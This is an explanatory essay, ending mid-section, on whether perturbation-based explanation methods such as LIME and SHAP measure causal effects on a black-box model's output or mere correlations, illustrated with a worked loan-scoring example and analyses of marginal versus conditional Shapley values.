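# Do perturbation-based explanations show how a black-box model computes, or only correlations in data?

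## What do perturbation-based explanations measure?

To produce a perturbation-based explanation of a machine-learning model's output, an analyst works from outside the model, changing its inputs and recording how the output changes. The result is usually a list of attributions, which are numbers showing how much each feature (an input variable such as income, a word or a patch of an image) contributed to a prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. Both methods belong to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make complex models understandable to people.

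LIME and SHAP are both still in use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes feature attribution as one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and their users, and lists LIME and SHAP among the main methods. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed 118 firms. Of those already using AI, 81% used some explainability method, most often feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%).

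### A loan model seen from outside

Suppose a bank buys a model from a vendor to score loan applicants from 0 to 100 using three features: annual income, existing debt and years in the current job. The model is a black box to the bank's staff, who can submit an application and read the score but cannot see how the model computes it. Such arrangements are common. The Bank of England found that outside suppliers provided a third of AI use cases, and that 46% of firms reported only partially understanding the AI they use, largely because it came from outside suppliers.

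Even a developer who has every weight of a neural network may treat it as a black box, because single weights mean little on their own. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that a high value of one weight can raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the others. Ribeiro and colleagues also had a practical reason to rely only on queries, since such a method works on any model and lets an analyst compare models of quite different kinds. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, couldn't query COMPAS, a proprietary model for predicting reoffending, so they fitted substitute models to its recorded scores.

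In this example, the bank's staff don't know how the score is computed. It starts at 40. An income of at least £30,000 adds 20, debt below £5,000 adds 10, and meeting both conditions adds a further 20. Years in the job have no effect. The bank wants to know why one applicant, who earns £45,000, owes £2,000 and has held her job for six years, scores 90.

The obvious experiment is to take a feature away and see what happens, but most models cannot accept a blank, so the analyst has to put some other value in its place. The simplest source is a single reference applicant, here someone who earns £20,000, owes £10,000, has one year in the job and scores 40. Mixing the two applicants gives eight combinations. Swapping the years in the job never moves the score, which leaves four distinct cases:

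| Values taken from the applicant | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither income nor debt | £20,000 | £10,000 | 40 |
| Income only | £45,000 | £10,000 | 60 |
| Debt only | £20,000 | £2,000 | 50 |
| Income and debt | £45,000 | £2,000 | 90 |

### LIME

LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") generates perturbed samples, which are copies of the input with some features kept and others hidden. With three features, an analyst can use each of the eight combinations once, but for a long text or an image, LIME draws combinations at random, often thousands of them. It then queries the black box on every sample, stores the outputs, and gives each sample a weight that decreases with its distance from the original input. Finally, it fits a simple model, usually linear, to the weighted samples. The coefficients of that model are the explanation.

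In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $x$ is the input being explained, $z$ is a perturbed sample, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which features $z$ keeps. The weight is $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls as that distance grows. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, for instance by limiting how many words can have a non-zero coefficient.

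For the loan, we can choose $\sigma$ so that the weight halves with each hidden feature, and leave out the penalty because three features are few enough to read. The fitted model is about 31.1, plus 33.3 if income is kept, 23.3 if debt is kept, and nothing for years in the job. An analyst would report that income mattered most and that years in the job didn't matter.

The fitted model gives the applicant about 88 where the black box gives 90. A linear model cannot represent a bonus that depends on two conditions at once, so it spreads the bonus over both coefficients and is slightly wrong everywhere. Ribeiro and colleagues require only that the explanation match the black box's behaviour near the input, which they call local faithfulness. They acknowledge that the black box may be too nonlinear even there for any linear model to fit well, and suggest reporting the quality of the fit with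 the explanation. The choice of features also limits what can be explained. In their example, the presence or absence of image patches cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is in every patch.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In the loan case, the features are the players, and the payoff is the rise in score from the reference applicant's 40 to the applicant's 90. A feature's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score when we reveal the applicant's features one at a time, averaged over all possible orders.

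If income comes first, it lifts the score from 40 to 60, and debt then lifts it from 60 to 90. If debt comes first, it adds 10 and income adds the remaining 40. So

$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\frac{20+40}{2}=30, \qquad \phi_{\text{debt}}=\frac{30+10}{2}=20 .$$

The two values sum to 50, exactly the gap to be explained. Years in the job add nothing in any order, so their Shapley value is zero and including them changes neither of the others. The general formula for a feature $i$ out of a set $F$ is

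$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is the score with the features in $S$ revealed and the rest hidden. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features it is always one half.

SHAP is a family of methods that compute or approximate Shapley values for model predictions. Lundberg and Lee considered every explanation that consists of a constant plus one term per feature, and proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The constant and the terms must sum to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. LIME's explanation did not meet the first condition, because it gave 88 when the model's output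 was 90. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values with the right sample weights. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, works this way.

Computing attributions exactly is slow because the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so in practice analysts sample subsets or use the structure of a particular kind of model. For a linear model with independent features, the attribution can be computed directly by multiplying the feature's coefficient by the difference between its value and its average.

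The uniqueness proof takes $v$ as given, so it doesn't settle how to define the score when some features are hidden. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that methods using the Shapley formula still disagree because they define this score differently. SHAP normally averages over many fill-in values from the data instead of using one reference applicant. It can draw those values without regard to the known features (marginal replacement) or draw values that are likely given the known features (conditional replacement).

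### Permutation importance and partial dependence

LIME and SHAP, as described so far, explain one applicant's score. Permutation importance describes a model across a whole dataset. Leo Breiman proposed it in 2001 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The bank takes past loans whose outcomes it knows, shuffles the income column so that each borrower gets someone else's income, rescores everybody, and measures how much worse the predictions become. Fisher and colleagues express the result as the error after shuffling divided by the error before. A ratio of 2 means that the error doubled, and a ratio of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the feature, as would be the case for years in the job here. The ratio can fall below 1 if the model treats a feature as a good sign when it is a bad one. This can happen because permutation importance, unlike LIME and SHAP in their usual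 form, depends on whether borrowers actually repaid as well as on the scores.

A partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in the same year, shows how the average prediction moves as one feature varies. Set every applicant's income to £10,000, leave their other features alone, average the scores, and repeat for £11,000 and so on:

$$\text{PD}(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\bigl(t,\,x^{(k)}_{\text{rest}}\bigr),$$

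with $t$ the chosen income and $x^{(k)}_{\text{rest}}$ the other features of applicant $k$. If half of all applicants owe less than £5,000, the curve for the loan model stays at 45 up to £30,000 and then jumps to 75. The average hides something, since crossing the threshold is worth 40 points to people with little debt and 20 to everyone else. Analysts who worry about this draw a separate curve for each applicant. Both techniques are, according to *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026), among the most popular to date.

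### Three choices behind every score

These procedures come from different areas of statistics and computer science but share a structure. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, examined 26 explanation methods and found that three choices specify each one: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to record, and how to summarise the effect. Partial dependence is not among the 26, but it fits the same structure because each point on the income curve is the average score with every feature except income hidden.

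| Method | How it removes features | What it records | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Default or sampled values | One prediction | Coefficients of a weighted linear fit |
| SHAP | Values drawn from data | One prediction | Average contribution over all orders |
| Permutation importance | Shuffling one column | Error over a dataset | Change when one feature is gone |
| Partial dependence | Dataset values for all other features | Predictions | Average, drawn as a curve |

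The loan figures show how much hangs on these choices. LIME gave income 33.3 and the Shapley calculation gave it 30, from the same eight queries. Only the summary differed, and neither number is a mistake. The choice of replacement can matter far more. Had the reference applicant earned £35,000, swapping incomes would never have moved the score, and both methods would have given income zero for the same model and the same applicant. (The correct reading would be that her income made no difference *compared with £35,000*, which is true.)

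Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that users should report these with the scores. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement presumably arises because the methods summarise the same behaviour differently, as in the gap between 33.3 and 30, but we can't determine how much from a low correlation alone.

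### What an explanation could be about

There are at least three things that someone who asks "why did she score 90?" might want to know.

Someone asking for an explanation might want to know about the model's input-output function, the rule that fixes a score for every possible application. For example, "With an income of £20,000 the applicant would have scored 50" is a statement about this function that a single query can check. Queries provide information only about this function, and Freiesleben and colleagues observe that methods like those above analyse the whole model as a mapping from inputs to outputs.

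Or they might be asking about the computation, the internal steps that turn an application into a score. The vendor's program could test income first and debt second, look the answer up in a stored table, or run a neural network, and produce the same scores each way. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) distinguishes functional explanations from mechanistic ones, which concern parts of the model such as layers. Studying the computation normally requires access to the model's internals, for example to copy internal values from one run into another (activation patching).

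The third possibility is the process that generated the data, meaning the reasons some borrowers repay and others don't. Long job tenure might well make repayment more likely even though this model gives it no weight. A model can also rely on something that has little bearing on what it predicts. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was informative about the classifier and a quirk of the dataset, but it would be a poor guide to what atheists write about.

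All three are reasonable things to want. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) states that both the model and structures in the input data are proper objects of explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a kind of user for each. An auditor distrusts the model and may care how it behaves on applications that no real person would submit, while a scientist trusts it enough to use it to learn about the world. Freiesleben and colleagues complain that research on these methods conflates the two purposes.

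I think much of the dispute over perturbation methods does come from this.

Much of the dispute over perturbation methods comes from confusing the different things an explanation can be about. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) distinguish explanations of the model's prediction, of the real-world quantity it predicts, and of elements inside the model. They argue that people who disagree about how to sample perturbed inputs often disagree, without acknowledging it, about which of these to explain.

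This confusion is easy to find in published work. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) classes LIME and SHAP as explanations of a model's underlying mechanisms, such as its structure or weights, although LIME and Kernel SHAP use neither. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* presents partial dependence as showing how a feature relates to the target variable (repayment, in the bank's case), but partial dependence plots show the model's average prediction. Even Lundberg and Lee open by listing insight into "the process being modeled" among the benefits of interpreting a model's output.

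The charge that attributions show "only correlations" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that LIME's coefficients merely summarise a pattern among perturbed samples, that a high score for income does not show that income makes people repay, or that none of the numbers shows the steps inside the vendor's program. An analyst who changes the applicant's income and sees the score fall from 90 to 50 has answered only the first complaint.

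## Are the results correlations, or do they show what causes the output?

In a table in *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) describe LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM (a method that highlights the parts of an image a network responds to) as "Correlational, approximate". They describe circuits, activation patching and tracing, which all examine a network's internals, as "Causal, structurally grounded" and closer to the model's true computation. They object that an explanation made from outside the model may correlate with its outputs without reflecting the process that produces them.

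Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu have a stake in this comparison. They did the work at Lexsi Labs, Sengupta as an intern, and they recommend DL-Backtrace, a tool that Seth and Sankarapu had developed with colleagues at AryaXAI. *DLBacktrace* (Sankarapu, Chitroda and colleagues, 2024) introduced the tool and benchmarked it against SHAP and LIME. This stake doesn't make their criticism wrong. The three also acknowledge that internal methods need a lot of expert labour, don't yet scale to the largest models, and may allow several valid explanations of the same behaviour.

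Sengupta and colleagues consider activation patching causal because the researcher intervenes on the network and observes the effect on the output. But changing an input and observing the output is also an intervention. They propose using activation patching to test, among other things, whether protected attributes drive a model's outputs. Anyone who can query the model can begin to test this by changing only the protected attribute in the input.

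### An experiment on the model

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, state this reply in general terms, treating an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output. They admit that the remark seems trivial but think it necessary because discussions of feature importance easily turn into claims about causes in the outside world.

To keep the two apart, they distinguish an object's true features from the values fed to the algorithm. The loan applicant's true income is what her employer pays her. The value fed to the algorithm is the number on her application, which normally matches her true income. If an analyst replaces that number with £20,000, her salary and her chance of repaying the loan stay the same, so any change in the score is caused by the new number.

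This experiment can lead to a different conclusion from the bank's records. Suppose that 80% of applicants with more than five years in their job earn at least £30,000, against 40% of the others, and that half of the applicants at every income and length of service owe less than £5,000. Under the model described earlier, long-serving applicants then score 69 on average and the others 57. Someone with only the records would find this 12-point gap between the two groups, even though the model ignores years in the job and the gap comes entirely from income. An analyst who changes the years on any application and resubmits it will see no change in the score.

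The gap of 12 points is a correlation, and the result of the edit is a causal effect (of zero). Janzing and colleagues express the difference in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which $do(X=x)$ means that someone has set $X$ to $x$, as opposed to $X$ merely happening to equal $x$. If an analyst sets the inputs in a group $T$ to the values $x_T$ and draws the remaining inputs $X_{\bar T}$ from the data as usual, the average output is

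$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_T=x_T)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})\bigr].$$

In most of science, estimating a quantity like the one on the left from observed averages requires strong assumptions, because some unrecorded factor may influence both the supposed cause and the effect. Here the output depends only on the inputs, and the analyst controls all of them. According to Janzing and colleagues, the only causal knowledge needed is that the inputs cause the output. The analyst doesn't need to know whether long service raises income, income lengthens service, or neither. Janzing and colleagues use the formula to argue for marginal replacement, because conditional replacement can give a non-zero Shapley value to a feature that the model ignores.

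The reply applies fairly directly to SHAP with marginal replacement. In the loan example, income's Shapley value of 30 was the average of two observed changes in the output, 20 and 40, each caused by replacing only the income.

*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "causal" differently. It considers the same operation, changing one feature while holding the others constant, and calls the effect "inherently association". Its example is a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, but ice cream sales don't cause drownings. Janzing and colleagues could agree, because the output they mean is the model's prediction, which the sales figure does cause, whereas Cheng and colleagues want to know what causes drownings.

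### What a LIME coefficient averages

The objection that perturbation results are only correlations is stronger against LIME. LIME fits a linear model to the results of thousands of queries and reports the coefficients, not the result of any single query, and fitting a linear model is a way of summarising correlations.

Researchers analyse medical trials in the same way, though, and a good trial can show that a drug causes an effect. If doctors assign the drug at random, the difference in average health between treated and untreated patients estimates the drug's effect, since nothing else differs systematically between the groups. So whether LIME's results are causal depends on how the features in its samples come to vary.

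In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked this out for the default version of LIME on tables of continuous features. This version splits each feature's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. To make a perturbed sample, it picks a random bin for each feature separately and draws a value from that bin. A feature counts as "kept" if its new value falls in the same bin as its original value. The weighting and the linear fit then work as in the loan example.

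They proved that for any model with bounded outputs, the coefficients settle down to fixed values as the number of samples grows, and they gave a formula for those values. Their formula ignores LIME's penalty on large coefficients, which has almost no effect at the default of 5,000 samples. With some rearrangement, it says that the coefficient of feature $j$ is

$$\beta_j=\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[f(x)\mid j\text{ kept}\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[f(x)\mid j\text{ not kept}\bigr],$$

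where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average that uses LIME's weights. This is the same comparison as in the medical trial, with LIME's random draws in place of the random assignment of patients. The loan coefficients have this form too. The weighted average score was 80 over the samples that kept the applicant's income and 46.7 over those that didn't, and the difference is the 33.3 that LIME reported.

A default LIME coefficient is therefore an average causal effect of an input on the output, so it is wrong to call it correlational. It is fair to call it approximate, because the average is over artificial inputs that LIME generates, and many of them may be nothing like the case being explained.

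A one-feature model shows how much this can matter. Let $f(x)=x^3$, and suppose that an analyst wants to know how the output responds to small changes at $x=0$. The curve is flat there, so the true slope is 0. Now draw samples from a Gaussian distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation $s$, and fit a line by least squares, without using bins. The slope of the line is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x\cdot x^3]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}=\frac{3s^4}{s^2}=3s^2 .$$

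The analyst would report a slope of 3 for $s=1$ and 0.03 for $s=0.1$. Only narrower sampling brings the slope closer to 0. Drawing more samples at $s=1$ doesn't help, because even an unlimited number would give a slope of 3.

However, $3s^2$ equals the average of the true slope, $3x^2$, over the same samples. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) studies this bin-free form of LIME together with SmoothGrad, which averages a model's slope over noisy copies of an input. The two methods agree in this example. A slope of 3 would correctly describe how $x^3$ behaves across a region about one unit wide, but reading it as the slope at the point 0 would be an error.

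### When an unused feature gets the credit

A more serious failure occurs if the sampler lets features vary together. For example, the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2$ has two inputs but uses only $x_1$. A sampler might draw $x_1$ symmetrically around 0 and then set $x_2$ to $x_1^2$ plus noise, perhaps to imitate a pattern in the data.

A linear fit to these samples gives $x_1$ a coefficient of zero, because the output is as high on the left of the parabola as on the right. It gives $x_2$ a coefficient of

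$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x_1^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_1^2)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})},$$

which is 0.8 if $x_1$ has a standard Gaussian distribution and the noise has variance 0.5. So the explanation gives all of the credit to a feature that the model never reads. Here the critics are right, and the coefficient is a correlation among the generated samples, with no causal effect behind it. An analyst could expose the mistake by changing $x_2$ alone, since the output wouldn't move.

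This error requires both correlated samples and a surrogate too simple to represent what the model does with $x_1$, so that the fit can use $x_2$ to approximate the curvature it misses. If the model were $f=x_1$, a linear fit would give $x_1$ a coefficient of 1 and $x_2$ a coefficient of 0, however strongly the two were correlated. But LIME is meant for models that are too complicated for a linear surrogate, so in practice an analyst should assume that the surrogate is too simple.

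Default LIME avoids the problem because it draws each feature separately. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that even a strong correlation between two features in the training data disappears in the samples. They proved that any feature the model doesn't use gets a coefficient of exactly zero in the limit of many samples, no matter how nonlinear the model is. This is because the two averages in the formula above are equal when the model ignores feature $j$ and the other features vary in the same way whether or not $j$ stays in its bin. In one experiment, they trained a model on wine data without letting it use the last six features, and LIME's coefficients for those six were zero apart from sampling noise.

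Independent sampling produces combinations of values that rarely or never occur together, such as an applicant aged 20 with 30 years in the job. It also doesn't solve the $x^3$ problem, because that example has only one feature and the error comes from averaging over too wide a region.

### Errors that come from averaging

Two papers by Garreau and von Luxburg show how this averaging affects LIME's explanations and can make them misleading even for the simplest possible model.

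In the earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a slightly simplified version of LIME applied to linear models. They found that each coefficient is proportional to the model's true slope for that feature, but the constant of proportionality differs between features. One of their test models had ten inputs and computed $10x_1-10x_2$, so the first two inputs mattered equally and the other eight had no effect. LIME correctly gave the eight unused inputs coefficients of zero, but it gave the first two 11.4 and −4.1. When they reduced the bandwidth, which controls how quickly a sample's weight falls with distance, from 1 to 0.53, the second input's coefficient also went to zero, but the first's did not. An analyst using that setting would have concluded that the model did not use an input it relied on heavily.

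Under the default weights, which the later paper covers, the coefficients of a linear model no longer depend on the bandwidth, but they do depend on the number of bins. Take a feature whose training values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and an input just above 0. With four bins, the input falls in the bin from 0 to 5. The mean of that bin is 2.5 and the mean of the other three together is about −0.8, so the coefficient is the difference, about 3.3, times the model's slope. With five bins, the input falls in the bin from −2 to 2. The mean of that bin and the mean of the other four together are both 0, so the coefficient is 0 whatever the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this experiment on a linear model with ten features, and changing from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

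LIME's formula measures the average effect of moving the feature from the middle bin to a random other bin. The zero is correct because the effects of moving up and moving down cancel out. But few people who read "0" next to a feature will understand it as an average.

For nonlinear models, they found further effects:

- The sign of a coefficient can change with the bandwidth, as happened for one feature of a model trained on the wine data. The same feature would then appear to raise the prediction under one setting and lower it under another.
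- Any two inputs that fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. If the bins for income run from £30,000 to £45,000, say, LIME can't distinguish an applicant at the bottom of that range from one at the top, even if the model does.
- A feature can get a large coefficient where the model is completely flat. Imagine a model that gives extra points only to people who earn around £35,000 and owe less than £5,000. An applicant who earns £35,000 and owes £50,000 is nowhere near that region, and no small change to her application would affect her score. LIME would still credit her income, because many of its samples keep her income and replace her debt with a low one.

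The authors consider the default bandwidth reasonable and expect the last effect to fade when there are many features, because such alignments become rarer. They also proved that a small change to a model's outputs changes its explanation only slightly. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) derives a similar formula for words. *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) shows that for smooth models, the coefficient of an image patch resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated gradients average the model's slope along a path from a reference image to the real one, so they are also averages over artificial inputs.

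### Tests of "explanatory inversion"

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, tried to measure a problem close to the original charge. They suspected that explanation methods may work backwards, crediting features for correlating with the model's output rather than for influencing it, which they call explanatory inversion.

To test for it, they trained models on artificial data in which they knew which features mattered. In the main tabular task, the target depended on two of six features through the formula $x_1\sin(x_1)\log(1+|x_2|)$ plus noise. After training, they replaced one of the other four features in the test data with a noisy copy of the target. The models could not have learned this correlation, so a good explanation should ignore it. In the image task, a network distinguished circles from squares, and the researchers added a bright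 pixel to the corner of every test image of a square. In the text task, a small language model was trained to detect the words "apple" or "banana", and they inserted an irrelevant word such as "peach" into 95% of the sentences that contained either one.

They then computed an inversion score, on which 0 is ideal and 100 is the worst:

| Task and model | Method | Score before | Score with added feature |
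|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear table, random forest | LIME | 21.8 | 39.9 |
| | SHAP | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Images, convolutional network | LIME | 53.8 | 62.1 |
| | SHAP | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| Text, small language model | LIME | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| | SHAP | 60.9 | 70.8 |
| Linear table, random forest | LIME | 0 | 0 |
| | SHAP | 0 | 0 |
| Linear table, neural network | LIME | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| | SHAP | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The scores rose in nearly every nonlinear case, and Tan and colleagues conclude that inversion affects all the methods they tried. The linear results are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. If LIME and SHAP assigned importance to whatever correlates with the output, a feature built to correlate with it should have misled them in the linear cases too, but it had almost no effect.

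The score itself is also difficult to interpret. It combines two quantities,

$$IS=\sqrt{\frac{R^2+(1-F)^2}{2}},$$

where $R$ is supposed to measure how far the attributions depend on the output, and $F$ how well they match the effect of masking each feature. In the main text, $R$ is the correlation between the change in a feature's attribution and the change in the model's output when someone perturbs that feature. In the proofs at the end, it is one minus that correlation. These definitions give opposite verdicts. For a linear model, SHAP's attribution for a feature moves exactly in step with the output, as it should, which makes $R$ equal to 1 by the main text's definition and 0 by the other. The authors report 0 for linear models, so they presumably used the version from the proofs. $F$ has a problem of its own, since an accurate negative attribution, for a feature that really does lower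 the output, reduces it.

A more basic difficulty is that the models may have used the added feature. Tan and colleagues assume they didn't, because the feature carried no information during training. One of the methods they tested, Occlusion, masks a feature and records how much the output changes, so it can't give credit to a feature that doesn't affect the output. Yet they report that all four methods, including Occlusion, gave the added feature credit on the tabular task. If so, the model did respond to it, at least a little, and some of the credit they count as an error accurately described the model. This isn't very surprising, because training on limited data rarely removes all dependence on an irrelevant input, and a network trained on images without a bright pixel in the corner may well react to one.

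The explanations also changed less than one would expect from the scores. On the random forest, the similarity between LIME's attributions and the true importance of the features fell from 85.9 to 81.4, where 100 is a perfect match. SHAP's similarity fell from 88.6 to 83.3.

A proposed remedy, Reproduce-by-Poking, nudges each feature a few more times in ways that leave the prediction unchanged, recomputes the attributions, and shrinks any that fluctuate. On the random forest with the added feature, this lowered LIME's inversion score from 39.9 to 29.8. The correction relies on further changes to the inputs, the same kind of experiment that LIME and SHAP already perform.

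## When a feature is hidden, should correlated features change with it?

To compute a Shapley value, an analyst has to score the loan applicant with some of her features hidden. Suppose the analyst reveals the applicant's six years in her job but hides her income and debt. The analyst could fill in the income and debt of applicants drawn at random. But applicants who have been in their jobs longer tend to earn more, so the analyst could instead draw only from people who have also been in their job for more than five years.

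The choice changes the result. As before, suppose 80% of long-serving applicants earn at least £30,000, compared with 40% of the others, and half the people in every group owe less than £5,000. If half of all applicants are long-serving, the average score is 63 with the first option and 69 with the second.

The first option is marginal replacement and the second is conditional replacement. Let $S$ be the set of revealed features, $x_S$ the applicant's values for them, and $X_{\bar S}$ the hidden features of a random person. The score with only $S$ revealed is then

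$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\text{or}\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Much of the literature calls marginal replacement "interventional" and conditional replacement "observational", and SHAP's documentation lists "interventional" as a setting. "Interventional" is easy to misread, because the intervention is only on the model's inputs. For this reason, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) prefer "marginal" and "conditional" in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*.

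Marginal replacement breaks the link between revealed and hidden features but keeps the links among the hidden ones, since the income and debt above come from the same person. Some methods also break the links among hidden features by drawing each one separately. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the analysts in its study rated this variant the clearest.

As Sarpong and Commey point out, the marginal and conditional formulas agree in general only if the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula but used the marginal one as an approximation because it is much easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal formula was the right one, and wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional averages. Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley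 Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says the conditional one is, whereas *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used SHAP software default to the marginal one.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Janzing and colleagues make their case with a very small example. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first: $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and half of the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). To explain the output at (1, 1), an analyst needs the score for each set of revealed features:

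| Features revealed | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the third row. When $x_2=1$ is known, marginal replacement still draws $x_1$ as 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average output stays at 1/2. Conditional replacement must set $x_1$ to 1 as well, so the output is 1.

With marginal replacement, $x_1$ adds 1/2 whether it comes first or second, and $x_2$ never adds anything, so

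$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac12, \qquad \phi_2=0 .$$

With conditional replacement, whichever feature comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing:

$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12+0\right)=\tfrac14 .$$

So conditional replacement gives half of the credit to a feature that the model ignores. This is consistent with the guarantee that Shapley values give zero to a player who contributes nothing, because the guarantee applies to $v$, the score with some features hidden, and not to the model $f$. Under conditional replacement, revealing $x_2$ raises $v$ from 1/2 to 1, even though changing $x_2$ never changes $f$.

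The same thing happens to the loan applicant. Her score of 90 is 27 points above the average of 63, and the two versions divide those points differently:

| Feature | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 14 | 10.3 |
| Debt | 13 | 13.3 |
| Years in the job | 0 | 3.3 |

Her six years in the job get 3.3 points because they suggest a good income. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* describes a similar case with real data. A linear model of diabetes progression used only three of ten available features, but conditional replacement gave non-zero attributions to the other seven too.

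### The formula for linear models

For a linear model, we can work out exactly what each kind of replacement does. Let $f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_jx_j$, and let $\mu_j$ be the average of feature $j$. Under marginal replacement, each hidden feature contributes its coefficient times its average:

$$v(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{j\in S}\beta_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}\beta_j\mu_j .$$

Revealing feature $i$ replaces $\beta_i\mu_i$ with $\beta_ix_i$ and leaves every other term alone. The gain is therefore the same at any point in any order, and its average is

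$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i).$$

If a model adds 2 points per £1,000 of income and the average income is £30,000, an applicant who earns £45,000 gets 2 × (45 − 30) = 30 points for income, however strongly income correlates with other features. SHAP's documentation gives the same formula for linear models.

Under conditional replacement, revealing one feature also changes the expected values of the hidden ones. Take two jointly Gaussian features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Seeing $x_1$ moves the expected value of the other feature from 0 to $\rho x_1$, and the Shapley values become

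$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2), \qquad \phi_2=\beta_2x_2-\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2).$$

The terms with $\rho$ cancel in the sum, so correlation moves credit from one feature to the other without changing the total. If the model ignores the second feature ($\beta_2=0$), that feature still gets an attribution of $\rho\beta_1x_2/2$. If the coefficients are 2 and 3 and both features equal 1, the attributions are 2 and 3 without correlation, and both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1.

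Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, taking $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ as the correct attribution, and found that marginal replacement came closer to it than conditional replacement. This result can't settle the argument, because marginal replacement yields that formula by definition, and anyone who prefers conditional replacement would reject the formula as the standard.

### True to the model or true to the data

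In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), who include both of SHAP's creators, argue that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. They consider marginal replacement "true to the model" and conditional replacement "true to the data", and support their argument with three studies.

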